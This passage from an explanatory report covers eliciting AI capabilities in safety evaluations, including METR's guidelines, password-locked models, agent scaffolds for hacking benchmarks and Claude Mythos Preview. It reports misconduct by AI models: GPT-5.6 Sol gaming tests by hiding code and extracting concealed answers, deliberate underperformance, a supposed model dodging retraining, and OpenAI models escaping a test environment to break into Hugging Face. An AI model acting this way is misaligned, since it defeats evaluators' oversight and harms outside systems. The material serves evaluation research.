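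- Someone might steal the model or fine-tune it.
- The users of a popular model will between them try many more prompts and tools than any evaluator.
- A developer could adjust a model so that it failed the particular tasks in the test but kept the underlying ability, and this is harder to get away with if the evaluator is working to bring the ability out.

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which includes at least some fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. The scaffold has to let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context. If several versions of the model or the scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

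Next the evaluator studies and experiments freely on a development set of tasks. The final score comes from a separate test set, because an evaluator might otherwise keep adjusting a prompt until it happened to suit the tasks being scored. The 2023 team ran this risk on a small scale when it developed its browsing tool partly on two of the tasks, or on steps those tasks shared with others.

The evaluator finds the main causes of failure on the development set, tries to fix them, and repeats. The guidelines let the evaluator move on after fixing every failure unrelated to ability, and then either dealing with all the other major types of failure or dealing with the five most important and seeing new ones appear in their place.

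Most of the judgement goes into sorting failures into three types.

| Type | Example | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after a good-faith attempt to fix it on the development set |
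| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave whatever failures remain |

The line between spurious and real failures can be subtle. A failure is spurious if it happens because the model lacks today's date, since one line in the prompt would fix that for every task, but real if the model lacks a hint that only one task needs. A little training could correct a model that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use, but a model that errs in both directions is probably poor at estimating. METR treats a browsing tool's garbling of one unusual website as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because special code for that site would help on only one task.

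METR offered some tests for identifying spurious failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct such a failure, and someone should be able to train GPT-4 to recognise it accurately. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction.

### Sorting twenty failed runs

In an invented test set of 40 runs, a model passes 20 and fails 20, so the automatic grader reports a score of 50%. An evaluator reads the 20 failures and sorts them as follows:

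- **Eight are spurious.** The model refused three times, handed in an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent three times, and lost two runs when the test environment crashed.
- **Seven are real.** The model misunderstood a technical concept in four runs and lost track of something it had read earlier in three.
- **Five are tradeoffs.** The model ran out of tokens through excessive checking in three runs, and the browsing tool garbled an unusual website in two.

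The final score depends on how the evaluator handles the first and last groups.

| Handling of failures | Runs passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Spurious failures fixed and rerun, and five of the eight then pass | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Spurious failures counted as successes | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Spurious failures and tradeoffs counted as successes | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |

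If the gate were set at 60%, the model would pass with its uncorrected score but fail with any of the corrected ones. The guidelines allow all three corrections, provided the evaluator decides during the development stage how to handle tradeoffs. Two careful evaluators could therefore follow the same procedure and report scores 20 points apart.

Rerunning a task after a crash gives the most accurate result, because a run that crashed in its first minute might have failed anyway. Counting the crashed run as a success is quicker and makes the model look more capable, which is the safer error if the goal is to rule out a danger.

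METR deliberately made it harder to lower a score than to raise one. Under the guidelines, a significant drop in the score after researchers exclude or repeat some runs counts as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. Researchers who suspect that a model memorised a task during training can exclude it only if they have specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution, and not just an unexpectedly high score. These rules make sense if the most likely cheater is a developer who wants its model to look harmless. METR later discovered that they work less well when the model does the cheating.

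Little evidence supports the classification. METR based it on experience of which failures had seemed easy to fix, and had not yet used it in a full evaluation. Nor had METR confirmed by experiment that the three types were natural groups or that they responded to elicitation as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Warning signs and a signed statement

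The evaluator then looks for signs that something has gone wrong with the test. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts at one ten-point task might mean the instructions are ambiguous, the agent sometimes crashes, or a lucky guess earns most of the points. Across the suite, success should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. A model that often fails easy tasks may have a faulty set-up. If scores are much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator has probably tailored the prompts and tools too closely to the development tasks.

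METR also recommended applying the whole procedure to a well-understood model first, to see whether the score is about right. An optional, harder check uses a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should produce the same score with or without the password.

Finally, the evaluator reads every test run that scored below the maximum and records why the model fell short. An outsider can then compare those explanations with the transcripts. The researchers also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough.

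In the first declaration, the researchers promise only that they know of no approach that would predictably help a great deal. METR acknowledged that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produced a large gain within a week, and the researchers don't have to rule that out. METR suggested checking such declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score, or by comparing the forecast with what the model later did. A developer that did this regularly would learn how often its evaluators' confidence was misplaced, which it couldn't learn from any single test.

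### Which steps software can take over

A release gate could automate much of this. Software can keep the two task sets apart, run every version of the scaffold, repeat crashed runs, and check whether the scores vary too much or follow the wrong pattern. It can also detect refusals and other familiar unwanted behaviours, since METR's definition requires that a model as old as GPT-4 could learn to recognise them. These checks mostly guard against missed steps, and a program may well apply them more consistently than a tired researcher.

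Deciding that a failure is real is harder to automate because it requires judging that no reasonable fix exists. The best evidence is that a skilled person has tried several fixes and none has worked. A classifier trained on last year's failures may also misjudge a new one. The signed statement is informative only if its signers have worked with the model long enough to have an opinion. A developer could automatically generate the same statement for every release, but readers would then learn nothing about the model from it.

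AI models could take on more of this work as they improve, but some recent evidence suggests they are not yet good at inventing tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models might be better suited to sorting failed runs, which has clearer right answers than designing an evaluation.

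### METR's assessments in 2025 and 2026

METR's published assessments of new models describe less elicitation than its guidelines recommend. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it had about three weeks with the models before their release and used only simple scaffolds. It expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores.

In June 2026, METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than ARC had had to GPT-4. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the scaffold for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In its account, METR does not say how long the testing took or mention fine-tuning the model. For the main measurement, METR used its own scaffold, a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting.

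METR calls the estimate in hours described earlier the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it reflects the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete, not how long the model can work alone.

Reading transcripts was very important for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with this scaffold.

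The 2024 guidelines suggest another way to handle these runs, which is to treat cheating like a refusal. An evaluator could change the instructions or train the model out of the habit, then run the task again. METR thought that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks could affect how often models cheated. When it discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Repeating those tasks with better instructions might have filled the gap, although a model could respond by cheating in ways that are harder to detect.

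METR also standardised its own work in January 2026, when it moved to a new task suite and to Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations (METR, 2026). It produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available or were never near the frontier, and some, such as GPT-3.5, because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. Any fixed scaffold suits some models better than others, so comparing models on the same scaffold is not necessarily fair.

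The old suite was also running out of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evaluation results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

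METR has begun to rely on evidence from inside AI companies as well as test scores, as in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Experiments with a planted ability

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows how much ability the testers missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and seeing which methods recover it.

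In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform tasks, including programming and mathematics, properly when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Since they could measure how well each model did with the password, they knew what performance would count as full recovery.

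Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the whole ability. Training a model on one locked skill could also unlock others, including skills locked behind a different password. This is encouraging because evaluators cannot write demonstrations for every dangerous task. Training on a similar but harmless task might bring out the dangerous skill, although the experiments did not establish how far this effect extends.

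The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. This requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations. It often worked too, but less reliably, partly because the model must sometimes succeed for training to have anything to reinforce. If a locked model solves a problem on average once per thousand attempts, there is a 37% chance that a thousand attempts will all fail. This difficulty matters most for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write good demonstrations of them.

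A year later Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind that was harder to unlock. They made the new kind by adapting circuit breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts on a forbidden task. In the new models, the disruption occurred only when the password was missing.

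The team tested three elicitation methods. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, such as by adding worked examples. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model as it runs, pushing them in a direction the researchers associate with good performance. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods tended to help, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

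One explanation for the difference between the tasks is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt has to get the model past the lock only once. A program may run to dozens of lines, and the disruption can return at any point. Whatever the cause, a prompt that works on a multiple-choice test may leave a more useful skill hidden. This is a problem for outside testers who, like ARC with GPT-4, can prompt a model but cannot train it.

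### How planted gaps differ from natural ones

The password experiments fairly closely resemble one situation that arises naturally, in which a model refuses to help or deliberately underperforms. Such a model still has the ability but has learned not to use it. Fine-tuning should work on many such models, and the experiments are good evidence that it can.

Most elicitation gaps are messier than the ones in these experiments. In a single run, a model might have a poor browsing tool, lose track of its notes, and give up too soon. No single change would fix all three problems, and training on a hundred good demonstrations would not improve the browsing tool. The experiments also used small models (the password-locked ones had about seven billion parameters), and the researchers had added the lock shortly before trying to remove it. A habit that a large model had acquired over long training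 might be harder to undo. A model that understood it was being retrained might also avoid the successes that reinforcement learning needs. The password-locked models had not been trained to do this.

Gains from training are also harder to interpret when the gap is natural. Researchers can compare a locked model's score after a few demonstrations with the score it gets when they supply the password. An ordinary model has no password score for comparison, and if it improves after several thousand demonstrations, some of the gain may be new learning. This matters little when the threat is someone who has stolen the weights, because a thief can train the model too. It matters more when only the developer can train the model, because skills acquired during the test might make researchers overestimate what users could get from it.

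The experiments therefore offer stronger evidence when elicitation fails than when it succeeds. If a method cannot recover a skill that researchers know is present, it is not enough on its own to rule out a skill in a model they understand less well. Success is weaker evidence because recovering a planted skill is a fairly easy test.

### Agents that stop too early

In June 2026, researchers reported a more natural kind of gap. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a smaller model that composed poems, which a hidden judge then scored. Each score used up part of a fixed budget. Opus had to work out from the scores alone what the judge scored highly, and then submit its best instructions.

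Two simple changes roughly doubled the agent's final score at every budget the researchers tried, even though nobody had trained it to hide anything. The first was to tell the agent that a nearly perfect solution existed. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus and a budget of 1,000 scores, this alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale. The second was to replace the agent, whenever it submitted an answer, with a fresh copy that had a summary of the work so far and access to all the earlier results.

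Simply pressing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs declared at some point that they had run out of useful ideas or could not improve further, with more than half of their budget left on average. When the researchers told agents to use 95% of the budget before finishing, the agents wasted much of it by scoring large batches of poems from instructions they had already tried. A long message urging the agent to make a real effort did not help either.

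The results support part of METR's classification. The 2024 guidelines list giving up with plenty of budget left, and assuming that a task must be easier than it looks, as spurious failures that an evaluator can easily fix. In this experiment, one sentence fixed much of the problem. The agents also used a smaller share of the token budget as it grew, so a large limit does not guarantee good elicitation. A gate that records only the limit would give a misleading idea of how much of the budget the model had used.

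The evidence comes from one artificial task with five different judges, so the size of the gain may not carry over to hacking or biology. If evaluators tell a model that a dangerous task is solvable when nobody has done it, the statement may also be false. But an attacker could easily say the same thing, which is a good reason for evaluators to try it. Unlike in the password experiments, the model's best possible performance is unknown. The doubled score shows that the first measurement was too low, but the second may be too low as well.

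### Missing details in published tests

Readers can judge whether testers made enough effort only if the testers describe that effort. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often academic papers include such descriptions. They collected 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law, education and programming, and could read the full text of 4,766. They used an AI model to extract the details and checked samples of its work against human coding and other models.

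Some language models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether this mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had any. Papers disclosed the prompting strategy more often, at 71.9%. Gringras and Salahshoor could check 3,052 papers for every setting relevant to the model, and only 36 of these papers (1.18%) disclosed all of those settings.

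The audit covered only what researchers reported, so a paper that omits these settings may still have used good ones. It also examined academic papers, not developers' release tests. But it does show that readers usually can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up. Many papers make this worse by generalising. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a whole from tests of particular models.

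They illustrated the possible stakes with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Starting from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, they estimated that nine successive downgrades, such as weaker reasoning, fewer tools and a poorer scaffold, would lower it to 9.9%. This drop does not measure the elicitation gap, because six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons and the three measured steps also switch to older models. But it shows how several moderate losses can multiply into a very large one. If each of nine choices keeps 90% of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, only 39% remains.

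The audit also found that researchers often test models well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is a little less than a typical step between major generations of a model. The figure depends on the assumption that most researchers ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

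Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions used models about as close to the frontier as papers with positive ones, after adjusting for field, year and journal. Reporting has improved a little. The share of papers disclosing every relevant setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

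## Hacking ability: fixed test sets and open-ended testing

Unlike the password experiments, hacking tests have provided measurements of natural elicitation gaps. Several teams have rerun a published hacking test with a different set-up, in some cases with the same model.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Most of these tests consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which come from competitions between human hackers. The tester hides a secret string of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to read the flag. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 tasks from the practice site picoCTF into a test for language models. Each task has an instruction and some files, and runs in a container, a sealed-off environment where a model can break things harmlessly. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from professional competitions, and Anthropic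 later used most of them in its own release tests.

The format suits routine testing because a program can score an answer by comparing two strings. No expert has to read it, and a plausible but wrong explanation earns nothing. A tester can reset the container and repeat the task hundreds of times, or give it to next year's model. Google DeepMind used 50 such tasks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest, and the researchers judged that it lacked the offensive capabilities they were concerned about.

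A model facing a CTF task knows that the target has a weakness, which *PACEbench* (2025) calls a "presumption of guilt". A real attacker may spend most of the time finding out whether there is any way in. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) adds that CTF puzzles don't adapt as real opponents do, and that a wrong move in a CTF has no consequences. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even the hardest CTF tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish.

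Most of these omissions make the test easier than the real activity. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks and 0–55% of the time once AI defenders were added. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate risk, but a test that missed these failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing against active defenders, though it warns that this is much more complex and expensive.

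A model may therefore be worse at real attacks than its CTF score suggests, and it may also be able to solve more CTF tasks than it did in the test.

### Project Zero's Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of security tests from Meta. In one part, models had to find and exploit memory flaws in small programs. They did badly, and the researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

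Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown software flaws, thought the set-up was unrealistically difficult. The model received a program's source code and had to reply immediately with an input that would break the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run anything or correct an answer that was almost right. Glazunov and Brand (2024) built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model browse the code, run scripts, watch the program as it ran and check its own answer. They first reran Meta's prompt on the same models, which lets readers separate the effects of the changes. The table shows their scores for GPT-4 Turbo, out of a maximum of 1.00.

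| Set-up | Buffer overflow tasks | Memory corruption tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| The same, with a more sensitive crash detector | not run | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32, with the detector |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

None of the improvement came from a newer model. On the buffer overflow tasks, the scaffold accounted for most of it, and repeating Meta's prompt earned only partial credit. On the memory corruption tasks, the scaffold alone and the retries alone each raised the score of 0.26 by 0.06, but together they raised it by 0.29. A tester who tried each change separately would have concluded that neither helped much.

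Some of the improvement came from the test itself, not from elicitation. Better crash detection more than doubled the single-attempt score on the memory corruption tasks, because the original test had missed some crashes. Many of those tasks also had an unintended easy solution. Glazunov and Brand reported a score of 0.76, but it fell to 0.55 when they removed this shortcut.

The same scaffold helped a weaker model only slightly. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, and as much as 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. They had left out that instruction to match Meta's prompt, and a stronger model could manage without it.

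Despite these scores, Glazunov and Brand thought models would have to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Much of that work is deciding where to look in a large system, whereas the test programs were small and always contained a bug.

### Palisade's plain agents

Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at the research group Palisade did much the same with the 100 tasks from *InterCode*. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, they reported solving 95% of the tasks they ran, compared with published scores of 29%, 40% and 72% from earlier teams. Their agent used ordinary methods. It reasoned before each action, made a plan, had common hacking tools installed, and could try each task several times.

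Those four scores come from different models, so comparing them directly exaggerates the gain from elicitation. The researchers also ran several models in a set-up close to the original, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Model and set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, Google DeepMind's test | 24 of 81 (29%) |
| GPT-4, original *InterCode* test | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools | 72 of 100 (72%) |
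| GPT-4o, simple set-up, one attempt | 26 of 85 (30%) |
| GPT-4o, simple set-up, ten attempts | 43 of 85 (50%) |
| o1-preview, simple set-up, one attempt | 49 of 85 (57%) |
| GPT-4o, Palisade's best set-up, five attempts | 79 of 85 (92%) |
| The same, with o1-preview making the plan | 81 of 85 (95%) |

Elicitation alone raised the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 26 to 79. Using o1-preview, a newer model that reasons at length, to make the plan added only two more. But in the simple set-up, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview added 23 tasks. The share of the gain credited to the newer model therefore depends on which change is made first, because better reasoning and a better scaffold partly fix the same failures.

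Several improvements contributed to the result. When Turtayev and colleagues removed them one at a time from the best agent, it solved between two and eight fewer tasks. One problem was the original limit of ten turns, because agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Google DeepMind's later rule, which counts a success if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands or output, would have credited those runs.

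The 95% score is somewhat inflated. Palisade's researchers excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed websites that no longer worked. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the remaining 85 tasks, its score would be 85%, and Palisade's lead would shrink from 23 points to 10. The researchers also refined their agent on the tasks they used for the final score, whereas METR's guidelines keep the test set separate. The models may also have seen some answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks looked easy enough to answer at once. But memorised answers can't easily explain most of GPT-4o's improvement, because it had the same training in both set-ups.

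### Larger token budgets

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Unlike designing Naptime or Palisade's agent, this required no particular technical skill from the operator.

Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly led to more failure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with Irregular, reports that this changed in about November 2025. Models since then could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

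AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of just over five percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If a developer's policy called for stronger safeguards at 20%, the model would, at that rate, reach the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A release test limited to 2.5 million tokens would miss this.

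Cost is a poor reason to set a low token limit. AISI spent about $10 on an average attempt at 50 million tokens and less than $60 on the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 CTF tasks in the suite that McFadyen and colleagues studied would cost about $3,550 per model. The result would still be a lower bound, because all ten models they compared on those tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

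Low token limits hurt results most on long tasks, which are the ones most like a real attack. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when comparing them over time. Among models from the past year, it estimated that progress was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that kept the smaller limit would therefore underestimate how fast models were improving.

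The AISI experiments also show why elicitation and model quality are hard to separate. McFadyen and colleagues held the scaffold and budget fixed and found that later models solved more of the hard tasks, and did so more consistently. Those gains came from the models, but testers can see many of them only with a large budget.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software.

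The usual tests could no longer measure Mythos Preview's hacking ability well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic could run. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws from a description, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only those results might have thought Mythos Preview was an ordinary improvement.

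A small team at Anthropic had meanwhile spent several weeks using the model to look for unknown flaws in real software, which it could not have memorised. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library. They also report thousands of others that they believed to be serious. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could not check most of the claims.

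Although this work was open-ended, much of it was repetitive. The team used a simple scaffold and gave each copy of the model much the same short request. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. A developer could schedule such a search for every new model. The search differed from Cybench mainly in that nobody knew how many flaws the targets contained, so the model could not reach a maximum score. People also had to judge how much each finding mattered.

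One of Anthropic's fixed tests began as exploration. While working with Mozilla on the Firefox browser, Anthropic researchers noticed that Opus 4.6 could find flaws but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. They turned this exploit-writing task into a test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, and removed some of the browser's defences. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

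That number alone makes the model's ability look broader than it was. Anthropic examined the runs and found that almost all the successful ones relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did best after the researchers removed them, and it could exploit four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two flaws than with them. The researchers suspect that it had recognised them as promising and wasted its effort on them.

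One of Anthropic's automated tests also showed the change clearly. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from 1 to 5, where 5 is complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

Anthropic says it restricted the model largely because of its hacking ability, and adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's own set of rules on dangerous capabilities. The four kinds of risk that the system card summarises under the policy involve chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic's staff therefore used their own judgement, after seeing what the researchers had found. This is a point in favour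 of open-ended testing, but judgement offers less protection than a rule, because another company with the same findings could have released the model without breaking any commitment of this kind.

### How large the leap was

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

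For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The index combines tests with different scaffolds and numbers of attempts, so the exact leads are uncertain.

Part of the disagreement came from people testing different models under the same name. Some outside testers had an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. AISI tested both. The early snapshot completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer snapshot completed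 The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so anyone comparing it with the early snapshot on that test would have seen no difference. Ten attempts are too few to measure any of these rates precisely.

Models already scored close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare the two, which added to the confusion.

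The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for that much searching. The security startup AISLE says some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. This is limited evidence, though, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out would be much easier than finding it in a whole project.

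The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

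Project Glasswing's results are poor evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws, because the model and the spending both changed at once. A fixed test could have compared the new model with an older one on the same code and budget, but Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

### Harder fixed tests

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two public benchmarks that were hard enough became available within about six weeks.

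ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A program grades how far each attack gets. On the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome for 21 of the flaws, and no other model achieved it for any.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, the same browser software and the Linux operating system. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, GPT-5.5 120, GPT-5.4 54 and Opus 4.6 15. Switching the defences on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero. The researchers told Epoch that probably only 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable, so Mythos Preview's success rate on those was about 27%, compared with 17% on the full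 set.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are as standardised as Cybench, with fixed tasks and largely automatic grading, yet they separated the models clearly. Much of the ability to separate models that Anthropic's older tests had lost by April was therefore lost because of their age, and replacing the tasks restored it. The researchers also gave rival models the same flaws, which allowed a comparison that Anthropic's open-ended search had not. Mythos Preview's lead was overwhelming on ExploitBench but moderate on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 had 22 successes on the Linux flaws to Mythos Preview's 12.

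But Anthropic had to decide about the release before either test was available. Open-ended work was useful because it did not require a hard enough test to exist already. Experts also had to build the new tests, and a future model will saturate those too.

Some of the loss comes from standardisation. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent uses the flaw it was given. This keeps the scores comparable but excludes successes through other flaws, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured the flag 226 times when other routes count, compared with 157 under the official rule. For Opus 4.6, the figures are 36 and 15.

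The time limit probably also matters. Mythos Preview's runs averaged 102 minutes, so many must have ended at or near the two-hour limit. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7's runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it exploited only 7 flaws, fewer than Opus 4.6 did. It looks more like Opus 4.7 refused or gave up early than like it lost skill. Under METR's procedure, an evaluator would read those runs before accepting the score.

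CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a scored hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation was not designed to measure their ability to do this.

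## OpenAI's automated test suite and its optional expert studies

OpenAI's written policy requires the company to run fixed tests on every new frontier model before release. Under the same policy, experts do open-ended, in-depth studies of a model only if a committee of OpenAI's leaders decides that it needs more evidence.

OpenAI first published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

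Each risk category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger. For hacking, that means finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or inventing and carrying out a new attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

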